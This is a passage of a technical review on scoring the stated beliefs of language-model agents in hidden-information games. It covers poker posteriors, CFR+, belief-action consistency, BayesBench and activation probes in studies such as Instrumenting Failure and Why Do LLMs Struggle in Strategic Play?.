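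Unreadable replies also affect which beliefs are scored. Flash-Lite gave valid replies 85.6% of the time over its first 25 moves in a game, but only 47.8% over the next 25. The score for later play therefore covers only about half of its turns, and its beliefs on the other turns may have been worse. In ordinary chess with the same instructions, the share of valid replies fell less, from 85.8% to 65.7%, so the length of the game explains part of the decline, and the hidden Regent appears to explain some of the rest.

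DeepSeek V4 Flash was an extreme case. With its reasoning mode off, it made only legal moves and a game cost about 28 times less than with reasoning on, but only 3.8% of its belief reports were valid. Joshi describes this as the worst belief quality he tested, but the figure shows that the model rarely reported a belief in the required form. We don't know what it would have said in the other 96.2% of cases.

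Even a valid reply may leave out part of the belief. The models in Regent Chess listed only their top candidates, and in 91 captures that Joshi examined, the captured square was on the list only 24 times. The model may have considered the missing squares unlikely, never considered them, or kept its list short. Small changes in wording can also affect the replies. Some models named squares occupied by their own pieces until Joshi changed the prompt to state which color belonged to which player.

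When agents can answer "Unknown", their score depends on how those answers are counted. Before the first day's events in Karpov's games, innocent players answered "Unknown" about three-quarters of the time. If these answers count as misses, the players identified 5.4% of the Mafia, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. Leaving them out, 47.6% of the remaining role guesses were right, slightly above the 41.3% expected by chance. The first method penalizes players for declining to guess, although that was sensible when they had almost no evidence.

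By the last round, the same players identified 93.5% of the Mafia. Some of this improvement may be real, but the game also gets easier because eliminated players reveal their roles, which leaves fewer candidates. The final figure rests on only 77 judgments from the games that lasted that long. Although agents' assessments are kept out of the game, the software quotes each agent's previous assessment in its next question, which may make the agent commit more firmly to a guess without any new evidence.

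How a model compares with a baseline such as a uniform guess can depend on which moves are scored. When Joshi first analyzed Flash-Lite's beliefs, he included the opening moves and found that the model tied with the uniform guess. During those moves, a model can name the king as the Regent because the rules say so, while the uniform guess spreads its probability over all the pieces. This early advantage hid the model's later losses. With the opening excluded, the model did clearly worse than the uniform guess.

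The choice of threshold can also change the results. To decide whether one player "suspects" another, Karpov had to choose how confident a guess of "Mafia" must be before it counts as suspicion. With a threshold of 50, agents' predictions of how others saw them were right 10.1 percentage points more often than a rule that always gives the most common answer. The advantage fell to 0.7 points with a threshold of 30, and agents did 7.8 points worse than the rule with a threshold of 70. Predicted suspicion exceeded reported suspicion at all three thresholds, so that finding is more robust, though the ratio between them ranged from 1.32 to 3.05.

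The baseline also has to depend on the player's role. Avalon is another game of secret teams, and *AVCORP* (2026) uses a version with three Good players and two Evil ones. The Evil players know everyone's team, but a Good player knows only its own. Since two of the other four players are Evil, a Good player guessing uniformly would give each of them a 50% chance of being Evil. Averaging scores over all five players would mix the Good players' inferences with what the Evil players already knew, and so overstate how much the Good players know. For the same reason, Karpov's figures for how well players identified the Mafia cover only the innocent side.

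## Scoring beliefs against what the evidence supports

An evaluator can compare an agent's stated belief with the posterior, which is the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to each hidden state given the agent's observations and a model of how they arise. Comparing the belief with the dealt card instead would require averaging over deals to remove the effect of luck. If the model is right, stating the posterior gives the best average Brier score possible for any player with the same observations.

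### The posterior in the example hand

In the hand of Kuhn poker described earlier, the agent holds the Queen, has checked and faces a bet. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold the King or the Jack. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these probabilities by how likely the opponent was to bet with that card, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the opponent bets the King with probability *k* and the Jack with probability *j*, then

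P(King | bet) = ½*k* / (½*k* + ½*j*) = *k* / (*k* + *j*).

The two halves come from the deal, but *k* and *j* depend on how the opponent plays. It is common to assume an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better on average by changing only their own. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker programs that learn to exploit weak play, lists the equilibrium strategies for Kuhn poker. After a check, the second player always bets the King and bets the Jack one time in three. So *k* is 1, *j* is 1/3, and the probability of the King is 3/4. This is the equilibrium posterior, and the agent's 70% is slightly too low.

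Researchers often measure the gap between two sets of probabilities by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|.

This is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no possible state in common. For the agent, it is ½(|0.70 − 0.75| + |0.30 − 0.25|) = 0.05. A 50–50 answer and certainty in the King would each be 0.25 away.

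The Brier score ranks these answers similarly but requires far more hands. Over many hands like this one against an equilibrium opponent, a player who states the posterior averages 0.1875, the agent averages 0.19, and a player who says 50–50 averages 0.25. The agent's shortfall of 0.0025 would take about 1,200 such hands to reach two standard errors, whereas comparing the agent's answer with the posterior shows the shortfall in one hand.

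That advantage depends on knowing how the opponent bets. If the opponent bets every hand, the bet gives no information about the card, so the right answer is 50% and the agent's 70% is off by 20 percentage points.

### Testing the move against the belief

An evaluator can also ask whether the agent's move makes sense if its stated belief is taken as true. This property is belief–action consistency. If the agent calls, it wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King. With a probability *p* of the King, calling is worth

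2(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 2 − 4*p*.

Folding always loses one chip, so calling is better whenever *p* is below 3/4. An agent that puts *p* at 70% should expect to lose 0.8 chips by calling and 1 by folding, so folding would contradict its stated belief.

| How the opponent bets after a check | Probability of the King | Error in the agent's 70% | Value of calling | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every card | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0 | call |
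| Every King, one Jack in three (equilibrium) | 3/4 | 0.05 | −1 | either |
| Every King, one Jack in ten | 10/11 | 0.21 | −1.64 | fold |

The consistency test uses only the stated belief, so it gives the same result in all three rows and doesn't reward accuracy. An agent that says 90% and folds passes, even against an opponent who always bets.

The test can also disagree with a comparison against equilibrium play. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player folds the Queen to a bet two times in three. Calling and folding both lose one chip on average against an equilibrium opponent, so the player does no worse by mixing them. Mixing discourages bluffs, because an opponent who knew the player always folded the Queen could profitably bet every Jack. An agent that says 70% and folds makes the more common equilibrium move but contradicts its own belief.

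Earlier tests of this kind used a language model to read the agent's prose. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) had a model rate whether each written rationale matched the action, and described the mismatches as a gap between knowing and doing. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) computed the best responses exactly, but a judge model first had to extract the belief from the agent's text, and phrases about likelihood had to be converted into numerical weights. Asking the agent to state its beliefs as numbers avoids both steps.

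### How CFR+ finds an equilibrium

Harold Kuhn solved his three-card game by hand. Leduc poker has 936 information sets and needs an algorithm, usually counterfactual regret minimization (CFR).

*OpenHoldem* (2020) describes the procedure. CFR starts with random strategies and passes through the game tree repeatedly. On each pass, it calculates how much more each action would have earned than the current strategy did in that information set. This difference is the action's regret, which CFR weights by how likely chance and the opponent are to bring the game to that point. CFR adds up each action's regrets over all passes so far, and on the next pass it chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, ignoring actions with negative totals. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies from all passes approaches an equilibrium.

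When a player holding the Queen faces a bet on the first pass, the opponent bets the King and the Jack equally often, so calling is worth 0 on average and folding is worth −1. A player who calls half the time and folds half the time averages −0.5. Calling therefore has a positive regret and folding a negative one, so on the next pass the player always calls. Bluffing with the Jack now loses two chips, whereas checking loses one, so the opponent starts to bluff less. That makes folding more attractive, and the strategies keep adjusting to each other. Their averages settle toward the opponent bluffing with the Jack one time in three.

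Tammelin (2014) introduced a faster version, CFR+, in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*. It resets negative totals to zero after every pass. In the example, folding can then come back into use as soon as it becomes the better move, without first making up for its earlier losses. Tammelin found that CFR+ was typically at least ten times faster than earlier methods. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), CFR+ also gives later passes more weight in the average, and it made it possible to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, a game with about 3 × 10¹⁷ states.

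*Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) presented a variant that was faster than CFR+ in every game tested. The extra speed hardly matters for small games, because CFR+ already gets very close to an equilibrium. In the five games that Kingston and colleagues use, a perfect opponent could exploit their CFR+ strategies for at most 0.013% of the game's largest payoff.

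### Stated beliefs in five games

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston and colleagues applied both tests at every decision. They used three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo). Each model played Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, Goofspiel and Dark Hex against four programs. One program always bets, one learned by playing against itself, and one plays the CFR+ strategy. The fourth computes its own beliefs and responds to them, except in Goofspiel and Dark Hex, where it follows a fixed policy instead. Each model played 10,000 hands in each of the 20 combinations of game and opponent.

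The scorer compared the answer to each separate belief prompt with the equilibrium posterior, regardless of the model's opponent. In the main runs, the models had no memory of earlier hands and ran at temperature 0, so they always gave their most likely reply.

Kingston and colleagues chose total variation distance over the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, because the divergence becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to a state that has positive probability in the other. The models often gave zero probability to such states. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so a single bad answer can't dominate an average.

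The table shows the average distance from the equilibrium posterior for the models and two baselines. One baseline assigns equal probability to every option. The other takes the correct posterior at the player's first decision in the hand and never changes it.

| | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All decisions** | | | |
| Stated belief | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Even spread | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
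| Never updates | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| **After the first decision in a hand** | | | |
| Stated belief | 0.420 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
| Even spread | 0.511 | 0.460 | 0.450 |
| Never updates | 0.491 | 0.419 | 0.417 |

Over all decisions, the models' beliefs scored better than an even spread of probability but worse than those of a player who never updates. Neither comparison is quite fair. Judging by the Kuhn poker figures, the even spread gives a third of its probability to the card in the agent's own hand, which makes it easy to beat. The never-updating player's belief is exactly right at its first decision by construction, and if that player moves second, the belief already accounts for the opponent's opening move.

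The later decisions are a better test because by then there is evidence to update on. In those decisions, Qwen was somewhat closer to the posterior than the never-updating player, while OLMo and Mistral were about as far from it as that player. All three models were much less accurate than at their first decisions, where they often only had to restate the odds of the deal.

At its later decisions in Kuhn poker, Qwen's average error was 0.50, the same as that of a player who never updates. For example, suppose the agent holds the King, checks and faces a bet. The opponent must have the Jack or the Queen, and an equilibrium player never bets the Queen here, so the posterior is 100% Jack. An agent that still reports a 50% chance of each card is off by 0.50.

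Some errors don't depend on any assumption about the opponent. Leduc poker has two cards of each rank, so if the agent's card matches the public card, the opponent can't have that rank. The prompt included this rule and an instruction to give the rank zero probability. The model's belief and the posterior still disagreed about which ranks were possible in 5% to 10% of all the Leduc belief reports, and in nearly all of these cases the model had given some probability to a rank that matching cards ruled out.

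### Whether the moves fit the beliefs

Kingston and colleagues scored each move by the probability the model placed on best responses to its stated belief. If the game would continue after the move, they assumed both sides would play the CFR+ strategy from there. The average score was 52.8% for Qwen, 43.1% for Mistral and 39.0% for OLMo. A player choosing at random would have scored 37.6%, 37.5% and 36.1% on the same decisions.

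These figures would be misleading without the chance level. A random move is a best response half the time in Kuhn poker, but only about 12% of the time in Liar's Dice, where a player may have up to 12 legal moves. Among the moves actually made, Qwen's agreed with its stated belief 63% of the time in Kuhn poker, where chance was 50%, and 44% of the time in Liar's Dice, where chance was 14%. The Liar's Dice result is therefore stronger. OLMo's 52% in Kuhn poker is barely above chance.

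Near-ties can also make a consistent agent look inconsistent. If an agent says 75% in the example hand, either calling or folding counts as consistent. If it says 74.9%, only calling does, although folding would lower its expected winnings by only 0.004 chips by its own estimate. But near-ties do not explain the low agreement. When Kingston and colleagues counted every move within 0.01 of the best as a best response, agreement rose, but so did the chance level. Qwen's lead over chance went from 18 to 15 percentage points, Mistral's went from 7 to 10, and OLMo stayed one point below chance.

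A more basic problem is that some models made the same move whatever was in the prompt. To detect this, Kingston and colleagues grouped decisions made from the same seat with the same legal moves. If a model played one action throughout a group although the prompts differed, they counted those decisions as state-blind. All of OLMo's decisions in Kuhn poker were state-blind, so it made the same move with a King as with a Jack. All of Mistral's decisions in Leduc poker were also state-blind, while none of Qwen's in Kuhn poker were.

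Of the 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, 46 gave the model enough variety for this check. In 8 of those, the CFR+ strategy's preferred move didn't vary either, so a constant move was not a mistake. Of the other 38, the model's move never responded to the state in 10, always did in 8, and sometimes did in 20.

This behavior varies with the temperature and the prompts. At a temperature of 0.2, OLMo's state-blind share in Kuhn poker fell from 100% to zero. With an earlier version of the prompts, Mistral was fully state-blind in Kuhn poker, while OLMo mostly responded to its cards. The scores for beliefs and consistency changed much less with temperature, so they are more robust.

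### When to withhold a score

An agent that always calls will act in line with its stated belief whenever that belief favors calling, but this agreement doesn't show how the belief affects the move. Kingston and colleagues therefore withhold a belief score if there are fewer than 30 usable decisions, or if the stated belief or the posterior can't be read properly. They also withhold it if the model never saw two different prompts, or if it gave the same move and the same belief across prompts that called for different beliefs. A withheld score still appears in the results, along with the reason.

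Three belief measures for each of the 60 combinations gave 180 scores, and the rule admitted 123 of them. It admitted every score in the two poker games and Liar's Dice, but in Goofspiel and Dark Hex it withheld the scores for 19 of the 24 combinations. In 12 of those 19, the model kept seeing the same hand, because these games have no chance events and the opponent played the same way every time. Two more had too few distinct hands. In the other five, the model saw different situations but responded identically to all of them, which Kingston and colleagues treat as a finding about the model.

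A model passes the rule if either its move or its belief varies, so OLMo's scores in Kuhn poker count as admissible even though its move never changed. To address this gap, Kingston and colleagues separately report results for the combinations in which fewer than half the decisions were state-blind. In those combinations, Qwen's moves agreed with its beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance and Mistral's 17 points more often, while OLMo's agreed 4 points less often than chance. The figures for Mistral and OLMo are based on only four combinations each.

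### What low consistency could mean

The experiment can't establish that these models work out a belief and then fail to use it, because only the belief prompt described the opponent. It told the model to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit. An agent might reasonably answer 75% to the belief prompt, then call in response to the action prompt because it suspected that its opponent bluffs all the time. Kingston and colleagues name this as the main alternative explanation, and they plan to repeat the experiment with matching prompts.

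A model might also act on a belief it doesn't state. If this belief were more accurate than the stated one, the model's moves should fit the equilibrium posterior better than they fit the stated belief. Overall, they fit both about equally well. For Qwen, the fit was 18 points above chance with the stated belief and 19 points above with the posterior.

Alternatively, the agent may use its belief without maximizing expected value. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) models LLM agents as drawing one hypothesis at random from their beliefs and then choosing the best response to it. If such an agent believed the King was 70% likely, it would assume a King and fold in 70% of hands, and assume a Jack and call in the other 30%. It would pass the consistency test only in the 30% of hands where it calls, even though it used its belief in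 every hand.

Results from other settings are mixed. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studied repeated games in which players choose whether to cooperate. The model formed its belief about its opponent in the same reasoning that led to its move, and in most games a correct belief was associated with a better move. This fits the idea that separate, differently worded prompts lower consistency, although the games and the measure also differed.

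A mismatch can also occur when there is no opponent to misunderstand. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) placed gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, in a simple grid world. In three hand-picked examples where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked but chose that direction anyway. These examples don't show how often this happens.

None of the three models in *Instrumenting Failure* is a reasoning model, and Kingston and colleagues make no claim about language models in general. They plan to add probes that decode beliefs from a model's internal activations, following *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026).

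### Following a belief as evidence arrives

Much of the difficulty in these games comes from the opponent. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) removes the opponent and uses hidden facts that produce evidence at random. It tests seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and compares their beliefs with the posterior after each new piece of evidence.

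In the simplest task, the model saw 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next flip will be heads after *t* flips with *h* heads is (1 + *h*)/(2 + *t*). Seven heads in ten flips gives 8/12, or about 67%. To measure the model's belief, Samanta and colleagues asked it to predict the next flip by answering A or B, and recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They repeated this with the letters swapped and averaged the results, in case the model preferred one letter.

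The models usually adjusted their probabilities in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%.

The posterior again rests on an assumption, since nobody told the models that every bias was equally likely. A model that expected most coins to be nearly fair should update more slowly. But the assumption matters less as the number of flips grows. Suppose a model began as if it had already seen nine heads and nine tails more than the reference assumes. After 75 heads in 100 flips, its estimate should still be 71%, compared with 75% for the reference. A different starting point therefore can't account for an estimate that stays near 50% or overshoots the reference.

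The wording of the question might explain the overshooting. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction for each flip is always heads. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the letter for heads may therefore be choosing the better answer rather than overestimating the bias. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of the model's belief is indirect and depends on the question's format.

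The error also depended on how the coin flips were divided into messages, although this doesn't change the posterior. The smallest Qwen model was off by 26 percentage points on average when it received one flip per message, 15 points with ten per message, and 18 points with all of them at once.

In the second task, the model received a user's ratings of 50 movies one at a time. It first had to work out which of four types of viewer the user was, and then predict how the user would rate another movie. The prompt described each type by its average ratings, with the movie titles removed so that the model could not rely on what it knew about the movies. The table shows the average total variation distance from the exact posterior for each question.

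| Model | Type of viewer | Rating of the new movie |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.614 | 0.281 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.613 | 0.367 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.558 | 0.498 |
| Llama 8B | 0.619 | 0.397 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.514 | 0.565 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.473 | 0.657 |
| Llama 70B | 0.454 | 0.530 |

Larger models were generally better at identifying the viewer but worse at matching the probabilities for the rating. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer a hidden fact without reliably using it in a later prediction. In support of this, some models predicted ratings more accurately when the prompt stated the viewer type they had judged most likely, though the gains were small and uneven.

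A simpler possible explanation for the same pattern is that larger models may be more inclined to put nearly all their probability on one answer. After many ratings, the viewer's type is close to certain, so a model that does this will be close to the posterior if it picks the right type. But it would be wrong to do the same when predicting the rating, which stays uncertain even when the type is known, because viewers of the same type give different ratings. Larger models would then get better at inferring the type and worse at predicting the rating, even if they use what they infer in the same way as smaller models.

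No model should have been expected to reach zero either, because the reference used the full spread of ratings for each type, while the models saw only averages. Samanta and colleagues therefore describe the reference as an upper bound on performance.

A posterior can also serve as a training target. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trained models to recommend flights to users whose preferences the models had to infer. Training on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian model produced nearly Bayesian behavior, while training on the correct answers was less effective. One likely reason is that the posterior shows how uncertain the model should have been, which the correct answer doesn't.

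### Whose equilibrium?

Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibria. *AlphaExploitem* lists a family of them in which the first player bets the Jack with probability α, where α is between 0 and 1/3, and the King with probability 3α. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) notes that these are the only equilibria. The second player's strategy is the same in all of them, so the 3/4 in the example hand is correct whichever equilibrium the evaluator picks.

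It would be different if the agent moved second. If it holds the Queen and sees the first player check, the probability that the first player has the King is (1 − 3α)/(2 − 4α). This is 1/2 when α is 0, and zero when α is 1/3, because that player would have bet every King. An agent that answers 50–50 is therefore exactly right if the first player follows the α = 0 equilibrium, but off by 0.50 if α is 1/3.

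If the first player bets, the posterior probability of the King is 3/4 for every α above 0. At α = 0, the first player never bets, so the posterior is undefined under Bayes' rule. Kingston and colleagues handle situations that their CFR+ strategy never reaches by mixing in a small chance of random moves. Here, that would make a bet equally likely with either card, so the posterior would be 1/2.

*Instrumenting Failure* acknowledges that CFR+ finds only one of many equilibria, and uses it because it is precise, takes little compute and is easy to check in small games. The paper treats distance from that equilibrium as a departure from a reference, not as a loss. Its data support that reading for the models' moves, which were within 0.01 of the best available value at 80% of decisions in Kuhn poker and 87% in Leduc poker, but only 51% in Goofspiel. For beliefs, an evaluator could measure the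 distance to the nearest equilibrium posterior, but the paper does not include this measure.

### When the opponent is weak

If an opponent always bets, an agent that notices this is right to report a probability of 0.5. But the equilibrium posterior is still 0.75, so this agent gets an error of 0.25, while an agent that ignores the opponent's habits and reports 0.75 gets a perfect score. The consistency test has a related flaw in longer games, because it values later moves as if the opponent played the equilibrium strategy.

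Kingston and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The posterior is exact for only one of their four opponents, and they call it a benchmark for the others. The problems matter less in the main experiment because the belief prompt asked the models to assume an unexploitable opponent, which made 75% the correct answer to the prompt. The models also had no memory of earlier hands, so they could not use them to learn how their opponent played.

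The problem is more serious in the runs with memory. When the models received a summary and a transcript of recent hands, their stated beliefs moved 0.05 to 0.07 farther from the equilibrium posterior. They may have been learning about their opponents, or the longer prompts may have confused them, and the score would be the same in either case.

To check that a player can gain substantially by exploiting a weak opponent, Kingston and colleagues wrote a program that counted its opponent's past actions and responded to them. Against the always-bet opponent in Kuhn poker, it won an average of 0.14 chips per hand over the first 100 hands and 0.34 after that. Between two equilibrium players, the average win would be only 1/18 of a chip per hand, or about 0.06.

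Since the opponents are programs, an evaluator could instead compute the posterior from their actual betting rates. But an agent playing its first hand can't know that the opponent always bets, so this reference would be unfair at first and become fairer over later hands. A fairer reference would also treat the opponent's style as unknown and update an estimate of it from the hands the agent had seen.

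### Games too large to solve

Kuhn wrote in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* that poker as people play it was far too complex to analyze completely because of the computation required. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ states. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) explains that no CFR-like algorithm can work through all of them, and that researchers long relied on grouping similar states and solving the simplified game. Errors in that solution carry over to any posterior computed from it. Kingston and colleagues concede that CFR+ does not scale to deeper games, and present their study as a way to build and test the method.

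In games that involve talking or claiming a role, evaluators often have to assume how honest the players are. *CoupVisor* (2026) does this for Coup, a card game in which players claim roles, truthfully or not. It starts with a 20% probability for each of five roles and assumes that players claim a role 85% of the time when they have it and 15% of the time when they don't. A claim is therefore 5.7 times as likely from a player who has the role as from one who doesn't, and a single claim raises the probability from 20% to about 59%. If players bluffed twice as often, or 30% of the time, the same claim would raise it to only 41%. An agent that said 45% would be too cautious under the first assumption and slightly too trusting under the second.

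Some checks don't need a posterior. Two of the tasks in BayesBench use written accounts of a dispute or a medical problem, for which nobody can calculate exact probabilities, so Samanta and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed how the speaker presented them. Two people who did the same thing should get the same verdict, even if one defends the behavior and the other apologizes for it.

In the disputes, the speaker's style made little difference to the final verdict, but taking part in a conversation did affect it. When a simulated user told the story, the models gave a lower probability that the user was at fault than when they read the same facts as a plain account. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, though the comparison can't show which. Reddit readers had already voted on each dispute. Judged against their verdicts, the conversation made the models less accurate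 when readers had blamed the user and more accurate when they had not.

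## Stated beliefs and internal representations

An agent that gives a wrong answer about the opponent's card may have failed to work out what the bet implied, or it may have worked this out but not reported it. Researchers look for the second case by examining what happens inside the model.

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate model that predicts something from these activations. Researchers train it on examples with known answers, which they get from the game log. They often call what a probe decodes about the game's hidden state an internal belief, although they disagree about what counts as one.

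### Using the log to train a probe

In the example hand of Kuhn poker, the software would save the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes "call" or "fold". The log provides the label, which here is the Jack. With thousands of such pairs, a researcher can fit a linear model. If *x* is the list of activations, the probe computes

*f*(*x*) = *Wx* + *b*,

which gives one score for each card the opponent could hold, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only *W* and *b* and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on hands that played no part in its training and puts the same question to the language model in words.

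Although every label is a single card, the probe can learn sensible probabilities because its usual training penalty is a proper scoring rule, as the Brier score is. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave the true card.

The method works only on open-weight models because companies do not provide access to the activations of closed ones. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) had already used linear probes on a small open model to estimate how likely a belief was from a particular agent's point of view.

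### Probes and verbal answers in three games

Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu released *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* in May 2026 and later revised it. They probed Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game.

In the repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time, and the prompt lists the payoffs for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds. The poker game is a larger version of Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. In The Chameleon, every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the group then votes on who the chameleon is.

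| Game | What had to be inferred | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game | how often the opponent plays A | probe |
| Matrix game, before the first round | the equilibrium strategies | probe |
| Larger Kuhn poker | an opponent's card | probe |
| The Chameleon | who the chameleon is | probe |
| The Chameleon | the secret word | verbal answer |

The secret word is an exception because it required a different kind of probe. Each category has its own list of 16 possible words, with no natural order like that of cards, so Sobotka and colleagues could not fit an ordinary linear probe. Instead, they measured how closely the activations aligned with the model's own representation of each word. This method is cruder, so the result does not show that the activations held less information about the word than the model's stated beliefs did.

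The overall pattern held when the experimenters relabeled the actions and when they rewrote the matrix games as business decisions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap outside games, where a probe could detect which of two things causes the other but the model's yes-or-no answers did not reflect it.

However, the comparison gives the probe an advantage. In the poker game, the probe was trained on about 1,300 labeled hands, while the language model had no examples. If the opponents rarely bluff, the probe can learn to predict a high card whenever the activations encode a large bet, even if the model has no information about how often they bluff. The probes beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the training data, so they learned more than overall frequencies. But some of their lead may come from information about the opponents that the language model never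 had.

Sobotka and colleagues also asked three closed models the verbal questions. The two that reasoned in writing before answering, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave much more accurate answers in almost every case. Researchers outside the companies cannot access these models' activations, so they cannot tell whether a probe would be even more accurate.

### Combining several inferences

To test harder inferences, Sobotka and colleagues told the models that the opponent in a matrix game was one of two types. In the one-step version, the prompt stated how often each type plays A. In the two-step version, each type played differently in red rounds and blue rounds. In the three-step version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play before comparing that with the opponent's moves.

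For the larger models, probes identified the type more than 75% of the time in the one-step version. Accuracy fell below 65% with two steps. With three steps, it leveled off or fell further, in some cases almost to the 50% expected from guessing. A more flexible, nonlinear probe showed the same pattern, so the linear probe's limits do not fully explain the decline.

The open-weight models seem to have had trouble combining the evidence in the two-step games. Weaker evidence could also explain their results, since some pairs of types are hard to tell apart even for a perfect reasoner. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were more accurate with two steps than with one, so the evidence in the two-step games was probably no weaker.

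The models' moves showed a different pattern. When Sobotka and colleagues supplied the payoffs in all three versions, Llama chose the best action 94% of the time in the three-step version, more often than in the one-step version, even though its activations in that version revealed the least about the opponent's type. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may base its choice directly on the payoffs and the opponent's past moves. If so, it can play well without representing the opponent's type, which the probe is meant to detect.

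### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

A belief can be inaccurate but still change correctly when new evidence arrives. To measure this, Sobotka and colleagues use the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC), which Imran and colleagues proposed in 2025. It compares how far a belief moves after an observation with how far it should move under Bayes' rule.

Take two possible hidden states, *z* and *z*′, and let *bₜ*(*z*) be the probability that the belief gives to *z* after observation *t*. The observed update is the change in the log odds:

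Δₜ = log [*bₜ*(*z*) / *bₜ*(*z*′)] − log [*bₜ₋₁*(*z*) / *bₜ₋₁*(*z*′)].

The Bayesian update depends on how likely the new observation *oₜ* was under each state, given the earlier history *Hₜ₋₁*:

Λₜ = log [P(*oₜ* | *z*, *Hₜ₋₁*) / P(*oₜ* | *z*′, *Hₜ₋₁*)].

The BCC at step *t* is the Pearson correlation between the two across many games and pairs of states:

BCCₜ = ρ(Δₜ, Λₜ).

In the example hand, the agent started at 50–50 and raised its probability of the King to 70% after the bet, a log-odds update of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. An equilibrium opponent is three times as likely to bet with the King as with the Jack, so the Bayesian update is log 3, or 1.10. The agent updated in the right direction but only about three-quarters as far as it should have.

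A correlation does not detect a consistent error in the size of updates. A model that always updated half as far as it should would still have a BCC of 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line relating observed to Bayesian updates, which is 1 when the updates are the right size.

In early rounds, the beliefs decoded by the probes had a much higher BCC than the verbal beliefs. But the BCC of the decoded beliefs fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. In the matrix games, the slope started near 1 and later dropped below 1, which means the decoded beliefs came to respond too little to new evidence. The closed models' verbal beliefs also became less coherent, though more slowly in the two reasoning models.

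For poker, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the Bayesian updates from the opponents' actual probabilities of betting with each possible card. This avoids the assumption of equilibrium play that complicated the scores in *Instrumenting Failure*, although an agent in the game would not know those probabilities.

The decline could occur because the model tracks only the share of rounds in which the opponent played A. With two fixed types, seeing the opponent play A is equally strong evidence in round 15 and in round 1. But one more A raises the share from 50% to 67% after two rounds, and only from 50% to 52% after twenty. The model's updates would therefore shrink over time and become harder to distinguish from noise, which would lower both the slope and the BCC. Sobotka and colleagues do not test this explanation.

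### From the decoded belief to the move

If the model acts on what a probe decodes, changing that representation should change the move. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model runs. In the matrix games, they steered the model toward believing that the opponent followed a different strategy. They compared its probabilities of playing A and B with those in a matching game where the opponent actually followed that strategy.

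Steering brought the model's play closer to this target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in the poker game, the rate was about 50%, so steering had no reliable effect there. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt changed the models' moves much more than steering did but did not consistently raise their payoffs. Some models evidently had difficulty choosing a good move even with the belief stated in the prompt.

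One reason was that Llama preferred the letter A, even when the experimenters listed B first. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but the probabilities it gave B when B was best were much lower and more scattered. Kingston and colleagues likewise reorder the options to test whether a model that ignores its cards prefers a position or a label.

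The revised paper relies mainly on a comparison of payoffs, which involves no steering. A program chose the best response to the decoded belief about the opponent's strategy, then compared the expected payoff of that response with that of the model's own play. The program would have earned more in about 95% of games.

This percentage is less impressive than it sounds. The experimenters drew the payoffs at random, so in half of all such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. If the opponent's strategy is drawn uniformly at random too, as in their experiments on belief formation, a player who always assumed the opponent was equally likely to choose A or B would still pick the better action about 86% of the time. The decoded belief would therefore add only about nine percentage points. A count of games also doesn't measure the size of the gain, since a model that gave the better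 action a probability of 99% would still earn slightly more by always choosing it.

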